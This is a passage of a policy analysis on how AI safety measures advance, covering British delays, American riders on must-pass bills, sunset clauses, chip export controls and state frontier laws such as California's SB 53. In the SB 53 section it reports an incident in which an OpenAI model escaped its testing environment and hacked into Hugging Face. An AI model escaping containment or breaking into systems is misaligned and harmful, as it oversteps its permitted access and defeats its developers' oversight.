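On 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee that international principles should come before a domestic AI bill. He hopes G20 governments will agree on a "Manchester Compact" in November 2027, covering human oversight, incident reporting, independent evaluation and beneficial uses of AI. He gave no timetable for a bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

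Six days later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, went further. *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that he thought legally requiring independent testing before release would be counter-productive. His main worry was that Britain might pass a law and then lose "access to the frontier models". *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) reported that he also said it was "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks go away.

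### Access to models

The main disagreement is over whether Britain would lose access to American models if it passed a testing law. Officials fear that creating a new regulator could lead AISI to lose the early access that labs now give it voluntarily. In October, Narayan said in a written statement (Narayan 2026, in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*) that the government had spent weeks working with the labs and the US government "to retain access". By then AISI was evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

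Members of Parliament see the same dependence as a reason to legislate. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in British frontier safety, including the lack of legal powers to obtain models or stop a release and of a duty to report incidents. The committee warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, or action when AISI and a company disagree about a model's safety. Its chair, Liam Byrne, says Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

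The available figures give some support to both sides. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU, which has a binding AI law. Even in the EU, most models arrived on time. European privacy and competition rules may explain the gap between the EU and the UK as much as safety duties do. The percentages also don't measure how important each model was. Losing one model that is unusually good at finding software flaws could matter more than receiving a dozen chatbots late.

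### How far copyright explains the British delay

Judging by the order of events, copyright was a secondary cause of the delay. Ministers had postponed the bill at least once before they decided to widen it, and they still opposed a testing law after they stopped citing copyright as a reason. Copyright was part of the plan only from June 2025 to the King's Speech, at most 11 of the 29 months between the election and December 2026, while concern about Washington and American companies lasted throughout.

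Ministers could have removed copyright in 2026 and revived the short bill, but they didn't, which suggests that copyright wasn't the main obstacle. They may even have accepted the wider bill because they already wanted to wait, and so had little reason to refuse an addition that would take another year to settle.

Bundling may still have harmed the bill. A testing law passed in late 2024 would have come into force before Britain relied so heavily on American models for cyber defence and feared losing them so much. But most of that opportunity had gone by the time ministers added copyright, because the government was aligning with Washington.

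### A clause in the cyber security bill

While ministers were arguing against an AI bill, they were adding AI powers to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects essential services such as health care, energy and drinking water and was already in the House of Lords. On 12 October the government said it would explore using the bill against loss of control of AI and would look at reporting near misses, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

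Days later the government tabled a clause that Smith said would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require developers to run tests and penalise those that refuse. Smith objected that the government had introduced such broad powers at the last substantive stage for amendments, when Parliament had almost no time to examine them. AIDA's critics had made a similar complaint about the lack of consultation on it.

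The clause is hard to reconcile with Reynolds's rejection of compulsory testing. The government could perhaps do so by treating the clause as a reserve power over AI in essential services, with no general duty to test before release. On Smith's reading, the bill could cover a developer if an energy company or data centre used its model, because the developer would then count as a critical supplier. The bill might not cover a dangerous model that no essential service relied on. Burnham has acknowledged that the bill does not fully address the wider challenges of AI.

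Even so, this late addition went further in two months than the testing bill had in more than two years. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the bill was due back in the Lords on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The cyber rules had already passed most of their stages, so the AI powers could advance before the copyright dispute was settled.

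## Measures carried by larger bills: technology and disaster-prevention laws since 1996

British ministers put their AI powers into a cyber bill that had already passed most of its stages. American legislators have attached measures to larger bills for decades, and some of the resulting laws are now 30 years old, long enough to see what became of them.

### How a measure gets into a must-pass bill

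The annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, begins in the House and Senate armed services committees, where members propose amendments. In June 2026 Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, got five amendments into the House committee's version of the bill for fiscal 2027, including a ban on Chinese optical fibre in defence networks (Ripon Advance, *Harrigan nails down five amendments in committee-approved 2027 NDAA*, 2026). The full House then votes on further amendments, but only those allowed by its Rules Committee, which the Speaker effectively controls. By mid-October the House and the Senate committee had each passed a version (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2026).

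Senior members of the two armed services committees then settle the differences in private, and they can add measures that neither version contained. If a measure belongs to another committee, they normally ask that committee's chair and senior minority member to approve it. Party leaders can also keep a measure out. Both chambers then vote on the whole text, almost always without amending it. Measures need not concern defence. For example, the act for fiscal 2026 made the families of firefighters who die of job-related cancers eligible for federal survivor benefits, according to Ripon Advance's *Several Nunn-backed provisions secured in final NDAA* (2025).

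Spending bills follow a similar course, and the leaders of the appropriations committees do most of the negotiating. Much of the government shuts down if no spending bill passes, so members face even more pressure to vote for one. Courts generally presume that a rider in a yearly spending act expires when that fiscal year ends, unless its text provides otherwise.

A sponsor can pass a measure faster by attaching it to such a bill, which already has a deadline and a place on the schedule. Members who would hesitate to support the measure alone can say that they voted for soldiers' pay, and a president who dislikes it may still want the rest of the bill. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution argued in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that President Trump wants more defence money and would therefore have to sign almost anything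 in the defence bill.

In exchange, a measure carried by a larger bill usually gets less scrutiny. It may also lack a committee or legislator who will protect its budget and correct its mistakes. Negotiators often add a sunset clause, which sets a date when the law expires unless Congress renews it.

### The two internet provisions of 1996

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 rewrote the rules for telephone, cable and broadcasting companies. Those industries had wanted the bill for years and both parties supported it, so lawmakers added measures on other subjects. In June 1995 the Senate voted 84 to 16 to add James Exon's ban on sending indecent material to minors online. In the House, Chris Cox and Ron Wyden preferred to let online services police themselves. A New York court had just held Prodigy liable for a user's post, partly because it removed other posts. The ruling gave companies a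 reason not to moderate at all. Cox and Wyden's amendment protected services from such lawsuits, and the House approved it 420 to 4.

The negotiators who combined the two chambers' bills kept both provisions. Senators had wanted the indecency ban to restrict what children could see online, but in June 1997 the Supreme Court struck it down as a violation of free speech. The Court noted that Congress had added the ban after the hearings or during floor debate. Cox and Wyden's amendment, now known as Section 230, protects internet companies. It has no expiry date and is the law's main surviving internet provision.

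The same could happen to an AI package. If Congress paired an override of state laws with a duty on developers to publish their safety plans, and a court later held that the duty violated developers' free speech rights, the override would probably survive. Negotiators could guard against this with an inseverability clause, under which one provision lapses if a court strikes down another, but Congress seldom writes such clauses.

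### Children's privacy in the 1998 spending act

In June 1998 the Federal Trade Commission told Congress that 89% of the children's websites it had surveyed collected personal information, mostly without involving parents. Senator Richard Bryan introduced a bill the next month, and the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act became law on 21 October, after congressional leaders put it into the spending bill that Byrd called a monstrosity. The act requires websites aimed at children under 13 to get a parent's consent before collecting a child's data. Edward Markey, who worked on the law in the House, later said he had wanted the age limit set at 16 but accepted 13 as the best he could get.

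The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act has lasted partly because Congress gave an existing agency, the Federal Trade Commission, the power to write and revise the rules. The commission issued them in 1999 and updated them in 2013 and 2025, but it could not raise the age limit, which is still 13 after 28 years. A threshold that negotiators accept in a hurry can be hard to change later, and frontier safety laws depend heavily on thresholds for computation and company revenue.

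The same spending act contained the Child Online Protection Act, a second attempt to keep sexual material away from minors. Courts blocked it before it took effect, and the government lost its last appeal in 2009. As in 1996, another internet measure from the same package survived.

### Cyber threat information and a ten-year limit

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015) lets companies share details of cyber threats with one another and with the government, and protects them from lawsuits for doing so. Participation is voluntary, and companies must remove personal information before sharing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026). Earlier bills had failed largely over the protection from lawsuits, Abdollah (2015) reported in *Massive year-end spending bill includes cybersecurity act*.

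This measure had received more scrutiny than most riders. The House and Senate had already passed three versions between them in 2015, and leaders merged these into the year-end spending bill. But the merged text appeared early on a Wednesday morning, and the House passed it that Friday by 316 to 113. The Intercept's strongly critical *Last minute budget bill allows new privacy invading surveillance* (2015) reported that the Speaker's office had dropped privacy protections proposed by the House Homeland Security Committee, and quoted a policy analyst who said negotiators had kept the committee's chair out of substantive discussions.

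New America's *Omnibus Funding Bill is a Privacy and Cybersecurity Failure* urged members to demand a separate vote. They did not get one, so opponents could vote against the cyber provisions only by voting against the whole package. Wyden, by then a senator, had spent weeks negotiating a tax cut for working families in the same package, but he voted no. His office's statement, *Wyden Votes 'No' on Harmful Cyber Bill*, quoted him calling the cyber provisions "a black mark on a worthy package."

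The Congressional Research Service says that recent inspector general reviews have not found companies or agencies sharing personal information in violation of the act. But critics mostly objected to what the act allowed, such as using shared data to prosecute unrelated crimes. A review for violations would not count those uses, so it is hard to check whether the critics' worst fears came true.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 had a ten-year term, which ended on 30 September 2025, just as the government shut down. The bill that reopened the government on 12 November revived the act until 30 January 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026*. The act lapsed again for four days before another spending bill extended it to 30 September 2026, according to Orrick's *U.S. Congress reauthorizes cybersecurity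 information-sharing framework in omnibus bill* (2026). A third spending bill extended it to 11 December 2026, according to DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026).

A long renewal of the cyber information-sharing law, which Congress passed a decade ago, has support from both parties, and the House Homeland Security Committee approved one unanimously. Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the corresponding Senate committee, is blocking it. He wants an amendment that would make it illegal for officials to pressure social media companies to restrict speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Each renewal gives lawmakers a new chance to tie the law to other disputes, such as this old one over platforms, even when the original bargain has ended.

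Three dozen business groups have asked Congress to renew the cybersecurity information-sharing law for another ten years (Geller 2026, *AI threats create 'urgent' need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*). They want the renewal included in the defence bill (DiMolfetta 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). But the defence negotiators would normally seek approval from Paul, the committee chair.

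Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat data, told Roll Call that existing sharing had not changed much. He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from joining, and said the fight had distracted from other cybersecurity policy. He also wanted Congress to update the act for AI, including by covering distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its outputs. The February renewal changed only the expiry date, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* (2026). A string of short extensions keeps the old text in force and leaves little time to revise it, although sponsors often defend sunset clauses as a way to make Congress revisit a law.

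### The TikTok law and the president's power not to enforce

In March 2024 the House voted 352 to 65 to ban TikTok from American app stores unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it. The bill had been introduced eight days earlier. It stalled in the Senate, where Cantwell, who chaired the Commerce Committee, wanted changes. In April Speaker Mike Johnson put a revised version into a package with military aid for Ukraine, Israel and Taiwan. Cantwell supported the revision, which gave ByteDance nine months to sell instead of about six, with a possible 90-day extension. Senators who disliked the TikTok provision could have removed it only by delaying the aid. The package became law on 24 April.

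The package also banned selling Americans' sensitive data to companies controlled by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Congress thus enacted a narrow privacy law in the same spring that its comprehensive privacy bill was heading for failure.

The TikTok law had no sunset clause, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld it in January 2025. It still had little effect for a year because President Trump repeatedly ordered the Justice Department not to enforce it. In January 2026, ByteDance moved TikTok's American business into a joint venture and kept a stake of just under 20%, the most the law allows.

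A federal power to block unsafe AI models would depend on the same discretion. If a president could ignore a dangerous release, it would matter whether someone else, such as a state attorney general, could act. Overriding state laws on frontier AI could remove that second enforcer.

### Dangerous pathogens in the 1996 anti-terrorism act

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a laboratory technician in Ohio with white supremacist ties, used a false letterhead to order plague bacteria by mail from a commercial supplier. Prosecutors charged him with fraud, because owning the bacteria was legal. Congress was working on an anti-terrorism bill in response to the Oklahoma City bombing, and its sponsors added a section on pathogens. President Clinton signed the bill in April 1996. Most of the debate had been about a different part of it, which limited prisoners' appeals against their convictions and death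 sentences.

The pathogen section directed the health department to list the most dangerous agents and regulate their transfer. From 1997, laboratories had to register before they sent or received anything on the list. But a laboratory that already held anthrax and never shipped it did not have to register, so the government had no complete record of who possessed it.

In 2001, anthrax mailed in letters killed five people. Congress responded by restricting possession in the PATRIOT Act and then, in 2002, passing a bioterrorism law that required laboratories to register any listed agents they held, secure them and submit staff to FBI checks. These rules are still in force. The 1996 section had left possession unregulated for five years, but it had also created a list of agents and an office with experience of regulating laboratories, which the 2002 law could expand. It is unclear whether stricter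 rules would have prevented the attack. The FBI later attributed it to a scientist at an Army laboratory, whom registration alone would not have stopped.

AI laws can leave a similar gap. A duty that applies only when a developer releases a model does not cover models it keeps for its own use, even though thieves might steal them or the developer might lose control of them. An early law with that gap could still be worth having if legislators were likely to extend it before a disaster, but in the pathogen case they waited until after one.

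### Chemical plants and a programme that lapsed

After the September 2001 attacks, officials worried that terrorists might attack a chemical plant and release toxic gas over a city. Congress debated a full security law for five years, with disputes including whether to make companies switch to safer chemicals and whether federal rules should override stricter state ones. In October 2006, negotiators put a short substitute into the Department of Homeland Security's spending act. It gave the department six months to write security standards for high-risk plants and the power to close plants that ignored them.

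The compromise left out much of what had divided Congress. The department could not reject a plant's security plan for lacking any particular measure. The law exempted water treatment works, many of which stored chlorine, and did not mention state law. The department then suggested that its rules might override state ones, which alarmed New Jersey, which had strict rules of its own. Congress used the next year's spending act, another must-pass bill, to let states be stricter unless their rules actually conflicted with the federal ones, an arrangement known as floor preemption.

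Five years after the law passed, the department had not approved any plant's security plan. The programme later improved, and by 2023 it covered about 3,200 sites and checked people with access to them against a terrorist database.

The original authority was due to expire after three years. Congress kept extending it in spending bills until 2014, when it passed a separate four-year law, which it then extended three times. In July 2023 the House approved a further renewal by 409 votes to 1. Days before the deadline, supporters in the Senate asked for unanimous consent, but Paul objected, arguing that Congress should first examine whether the programme duplicated others. The authority lapsed on 28 July, and that December's defence act did not revive it.

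### What a sunset clause is worth

Sunset clauses can win votes, because opponents concede less when a law is temporary. Suppose a frontier safety law has a 20% chance of passing if permanent and a 50% chance if it expires after three years, and each renewal would last another three years. The table gives the average number of years the law would be in force over the next 12, assuming Congress never revives a lapsed law.

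| Type of law | Chance of passing | Chance of each renewal | Average years in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent | 20% | No renewal needed | 2.4 |
| Three-year term | 50% | 90% | 5.2 |
| Three-year term | 50% | 50% | 2.8 |
| Three-year term | 50% | 30% | 2.1 |

With these numbers, the temporary law is better unless the chance of each renewal falls below about 39%. Shorter terms make a lapse more likely. If Congress has a 90% chance of approving each renewal, a law with three-year terms has a 73% chance of lasting 12 years without a lapse, while a law with one-year terms has a 31% chance.

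The chance of renewal depends on who will ask for it and when the law expires. Businesses lobby for CISA 2015 because it protects them. Major chemical companies also wanted to keep their programme, but it lapsed, so industry support does not guarantee renewal. CISA 2015 now expires when a spending bill is due, so negotiators can extend it in that bill. The chemical programme expired in late July, when no such bill was about to pass, so a single senator could stop a renewal that nearly the whole House had supported. Sponsors of a temporary frontier law would do well to have it expire on 30 September, when the fiscal year ends.

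A temporary measure can also become permanent. The 1998 spending act barred states and cities from imposing new taxes on internet access for three years. Congress renewed the ban repeatedly and made it permanent in 2016. The ban overrode state law for the same initial term as the override in the Great American AI Act. Safety advocates who accept a three-year override can therefore expect a campaign to extend it. They would have more leverage if the federal safety duties expired on the same day, because companies that wanted to keep the override would have a reason to accept renewing both. However, Congress could still renew only one.

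### Two studies in defence acts

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act is the clearest example of a measure on catastrophic risk in general being enacted through a must-pass bill. Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican, and Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, introduced it in June 2022. It covers events serious enough to set back human civilisation worldwide, and lists AI as a possible cause, along with pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids, supervolcanoes and severe climate change. It became law that December as part of the defence act for fiscal 2023.

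The senators' original bill would have created an interagency committee on catastrophic risk. The final version instead assigned the work to the homeland security secretary and the head of FEMA, the federal disaster agency. They had to assess the risks within a year and every ten years after that, add a strategy for meeting people's basic needs to the government's disaster plans, and test that strategy in an exercise.

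The research organisation RAND published the assessment in October 2024, ten months after the deadline. It found that catastrophic risk had been growing and would probably keep growing over the next decade. But the act does not require companies to do anything in response, and ten years between assessments is far too long for AI. The act also lost one of the senators behind it when Portman retired, 11 days after President Biden signed it. Peters retires in January 2027.

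The defence act for fiscal 2026 required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI by April 2026. Its members, senior civilian and military officials, are to study how the most capable systems may develop, including systems that could match or exceed people at most mental work, and how the military can keep control of them. Their report to Congress is due by the end of January 2027, and the committee ends that December. The committee's work may inform later laws, but its remit covers the armed forces, and it has no authority over what frontier developers build or release.

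Neither measure was prominent enough to provoke much opposition. Negotiators of the 2026 act left out a much more contested AI measure, which would have overridden state laws. They also dropped the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American buyers before selling advanced chips to China.

### Chip export controls in the next defence bill

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lobbied against the GAIN AI Act with the White House's backing, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). A year later, Nvidia's opponents were close to winning a stronger measure. In July 2026, supporters of three export-control bills moved to add them to the defence bill for fiscal 2027, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026).

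- The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell line to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It would also restrict Chinese firms' remote use of advanced chips in data centres abroad, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips shipped abroad, so that officials could detect smuggling.
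- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of the machines that make advanced chips, and give allied governments 150 days to adopt similar controls. Negotiators softened the rule on servicing, so companies such as the Dutch firm ASML would need American permission where an earlier version had imposed a ban.

In November, House Speaker Johnson said that Congress was moving towards limits on China's access to Nvidia chips after allegations about Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a businesswoman whom US authorities suspect of spying for China, according to The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). Days earlier, Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) reported that lawmakers had lined up three chip measures for possible inclusion. As Kingdon would have expected, the sponsors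 already had their text when the scandal made the bills harder to oppose.

On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include the three bills. He had not signalled support before, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). House and Senate leaders had already agreed, so Scott's was the last approval the negotiators needed, Faisal reported. The negotiators had not released the final text as of 4 December. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Marketplace that at least a couple of the measures had up to a 65% chance of passing. That estimate seems cautious if every committee has agreed, though leaders have removed provisions from defence bills late in the process before.

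These controls could slow Chinese developers, and location tracking might eventually help governments find out who has enough chips to train a very large model. Safety groups support the three bills partly as a step towards controlling the most powerful systems. But even if all three pass, American frontier companies will have no new safety duties at home, such as testing or securing their models.

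### How the cases compare

The first five rows below cover technology laws, and the rest concern disasters or the control of advanced AI.

| Measure and larger bill | Passed? | Strength | Sunset clause | In force in early December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet indecency ban, 1996 telecommunications act | Yes | Criminal penalties | None | No, the Supreme Court struck it down in 1997 |
| Section 230, same act | Yes | Broad protection from lawsuits | None | Yes |
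| Children's privacy, 1998 spending act | Yes | Binding rules and fines | None | Yes |
| CISA 2015, 2015 spending act | Yes | Voluntary, with legal protection | Ten years, then short extensions | Yes, until 11 December |
| TikTok sale, 2024 foreign aid package | Yes | Ban unless the owner sold | None | Yes, after a year without enforcement |
| Pathogen transfers, 1996 anti-terrorism act | Yes | Binding, but did not cover possession | None | Yes, in the stronger form of 2002 |
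| Chemical plant security, 2006 spending act | Yes | Binding, with large exemptions | Three years, then repeated extensions | No, lapsed in 2023 |
| Global catastrophic risk, fiscal 2023 defence act | Yes | Assessment and planning | None | Yes |
| AI steering committee, fiscal 2026 defence act | Yes | Study and advice | End of 2027 | Yes |
| Chip export controls, fiscal 2027 defence bill | Not yet | Binding limits on sales | Ban on the best chips lasts at least 18 months | Not yet law |

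Of the four disaster and advanced-AI measures that have become law, the two that bound private organisations followed terrorist attacks. The two from recent defence acts followed no attack and produced studies. This suggests that a must-pass bill can carry a strong rule when the danger is already vivid, but otherwise carries a weak one more easily. Four cases are too few to establish this, and the chip controls may soon be an exception, since they rest on fear of China and a scandal about one company.

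The table also makes attaching a measure look easier than it is, because nine of the ten measures became law. Most of the bills in Krutz's study never got into a package, and later writers rarely notice measures like that. Some sponsors have probably abandoned a frontier safety rule after one committee chair privately said no, and others may have weakened theirs before asking. A list of famous riders also overstates how much riders matter, since few people remember the ones that changed nothing.

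Occasionally a package collapses in public, which reveals the measures it would have carried. In December 2024 congressional leaders agreed on a spending bill of more than 1,500 pages. It contained limits on American investment in Chinese technology and the Take It Down Act, which bans publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Elon Musk and Trump attacked the bill, and leaders replaced it with one of about 120 pages that left both measures out. Congress passed the Take It Down Act separately the following spring and included the investment limits in the next defence act, a year later.

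## Frontier safety laws passed or proposed on their own

Some frontier safety measures have gone forward as separate bills, as the Take It Down Act did after its package collapsed. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws that deal almost entirely with the most capable models. Members of Congress have proposed several such bills, but none has become law.

### California's first attempt

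In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 operations. According to the *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025), developers would have had to secure such a model and be able to shut it down before they began training it. Before release, they would have had to assess whether it could cause or enable critical harm, and the bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. It would also have required outside audits, created a state Board of Frontier Models, and made operators of large computing clusters check whether customers intended to train a covered model.

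If a model caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the developer could have owed up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, and up to 30% for a repeat offence.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest models, though smaller, specialised ones might be as dangerous, and that it did not account for whether a system was used in high-risk settings. But he wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

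SB 1047 contained nothing on privacy, antitrust, copyright or children, so its failure can't be blamed on a dispute over any of those issues. If anything, Newsom thought the bill's coverage was too narrow. Leicht argued that outside allies such as SAG-AFTRA had hurt the bill, but those allies had endorsed it without adding their own demands to the text.

### What SB 53 kept and what it dropped

After the veto, Newsom commissioned a working group led by three academics, which in June 2025 recommended transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation. Wiener had already introduced SB 53, which at first contained only whistleblower protections and a public computing project called CalCompute, two of the less disputed parts of SB 1047. The state Senate passed that version 37 to 0. In July, after the working group reported, Wiener added the frontier safety duties to the bill. Newsom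 signed it in September 2025.

| | SB 1047, vetoed | SB 53, signed |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models above 10^26 operations that cost over $100 million | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with most duties only for those with over $500 million in revenue |
| Dangerous models | Developer may not release them | Developer must explain how it assesses and reduces the risk |
| Outside audits | Required | Not required |
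| Changing the definitions | State board | Legislature, after yearly advice from a state department |
| Highest penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
| Checks on computing customers | Required | Not required |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes, for employees who work on safety |
| CalCompute | Yes | Yes |

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and prohibits them from making materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The state can therefore punish a company for breaking its own plan but not for writing a weak one. The law also covers models that a company uses only internally, which rules triggered by release would miss. Large developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models.

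Legislators weakened SB 53 again before the final vote. They removed audits that would have started in 2030, raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million. They also narrowed the reporting rules, so that the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control must be reported only if it leads to death or injury.

That last change looks worse after an incident in 2026. The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu says that an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, escaped its testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Under California's definition, a company would have to report such an escape only if it caused injury or some other catastrophic harm, or if the model had deceived its developer in a way that materially raised the risk of catastrophe.

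If SB 53 kept, say, 30% of SB 1047's strength, Wiener would have done better to reintroduce SB 1047 only if it had more than a 30% chance of becoming law. That seems optimistic, since the same governor had just vetoed it. The weaker bill also won over part of the industry. Anthropic supported it, and three business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, said they would drop their opposition if legislators amended it.

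### A computing project inside the bill, chatbots outside it

CalCompute is the one part of SB 53 that looks like a concession meant to win support. The law sets up a 14-member consortium to plan a public computing cluster, preferably at the University of California. Universities and research laboratories get four seats, technical experts four, unions three and public-interest groups three. Universities and unions could gain something from a bill whose other provisions hardly affect them. The concession committed the state to little, because the consortium depends on funding from the legislature and its first task is to write a report, due on 1 January 2027.

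CalCompute was in both bills, so it can't explain why Newsom signed SB 53 and vetoed SB 1047. It probably helped SB 53 by giving Wiener an uncontroversial bill that he could later add the safety duties to.

The same legislature dealt with companion chatbots in separate bills. SB 243, which Newsom signed two weeks after SB 53, requires chatbot operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. On the same day he vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill on children's chatbots, because he feared it would in effect ban minors from using them. If legislators had put AB 1064 and SB 53 in one bill, Newsom would have had to accept or reject both, because a California governor can veto part of a bill only if that part spends money.

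Frontier safety bills in California and Illinois were kept separate partly for legal reasons, since both state constitutions limit each bill to one subject. Courts interpret that limit loosely, but a package like the ones Congress assembles, covering frontier testing, satire and app stores, would invite a lawsuit.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reported that earlier amendments had removed the bill's requirement for outside audits. Governor Kathy Hochul still thought the bill too broad and vague, and proposed replacing much of it with language from California's law. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reported that talks seemed to have reached a stalemate before legislative leaders won some changes.

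The main difference between the California and New York laws concerned incident reporting. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York gives them 72 hours, which can start when a company reasonably believes that an incident has happened. Hochul signed New York's act in December 2025, about a week after President Trump's order against state AI laws, on the understanding that legislators would amend it. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026.

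The final act also created a specialised office in the Department of Financial Services with the power to write rules; California has no such office (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026)). Large developers will pay for the office through a levy and file a disclosure statement every two years. Penalties run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but only the attorney general can sue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*.

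Illinois enacted its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July 2026. The act copies most of its duties from the other two states' laws and adds a yearly audit by an independent third party, which no state had required before (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The House passed it 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, MeriTalk reported.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
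|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025, final version March 2026 | July 2026 |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Main addition | Published frameworks, confidential reports on internal use | 72-hour reporting, a dedicated office | Audits, stronger internal whistleblowing rules |

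The three laws are similar enough that a developer can follow one set of procedures across the country. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) calls the result a de facto national standard, and Illinois lawmakers estimated that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026). California and Illinois also barred cities and counties from making their own rules on frontier AI, a small version of the federal override of state laws that companies want.

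### How the FRONTIER Act left the larger draft

On 23 July 2026, seven weeks after releasing the Great American AI Act as a draft, Obernolte and Trahan introduced its frontier part separately as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. They had four other co-sponsors, two from each party. The bill defines catastrophic risk much as California does, with the same thresholds for casualties and damage (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). It calls for risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that depend on the developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

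Scott Peters, a California Democrat, said he had supported the June draft so that its sponsors could develop a better bill, which comments from researchers and civil society had made possible (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte). On this account, the large draft was a way to collect objections before the sponsors settled on a bill they could advance.

Safety groups still objected to the FRONTIER Act, despite its narrower subject. Its override of state laws had no end date, while the June draft's would have ended after three years. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) also complained that the override would take effect immediately, while the private auditing system meant to replace state oversight would take years to build. If Congress had passed the bill at the end of 2026 and the system had taken two years to build, federal audits would have begun about a year later than the Illinois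 audits they replaced would have. ARI also feared that loose drafting could extend the override to laws protecting patients and consumers, and it objected that developers would still decide whether to release a dangerous model.

The bill moved faster than the draft. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September. Saxena describes one with transparency, incident-reporting and outside-audit requirements, which fits the FRONTIER Act.

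Trahan has since revised the bill so that stricter state laws would survive, which was the safety groups' main demand. Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the July version, is not sponsoring the new one, though Trahan says they are still talking.

### The MONITOR and SAFE AI bills

Two stronger proposals appeared in early December. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December (Targeted News Service). Representatives Sara Jacobs (D-California), Don Beyer (D-Virginia) and Celeste Maloy (R-Utah) released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, after publishing an outline in November.

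Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare these two bills with the revised FRONTIER Act in *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the newsletter Transformer. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| | FRONTIER, July | FRONTIER, revised | MONITOR | SAFE AI, draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates | Private auditors | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government staff inside the companies |
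| Rule for release | Developer decides | No binding federal standards, but government can block | Government must approve | Government sets standards and can block |
| Stricter state frontier laws | Overridden | Remain | Remain | Remain |
| Republican sponsor | Yes | None | None | Yes |

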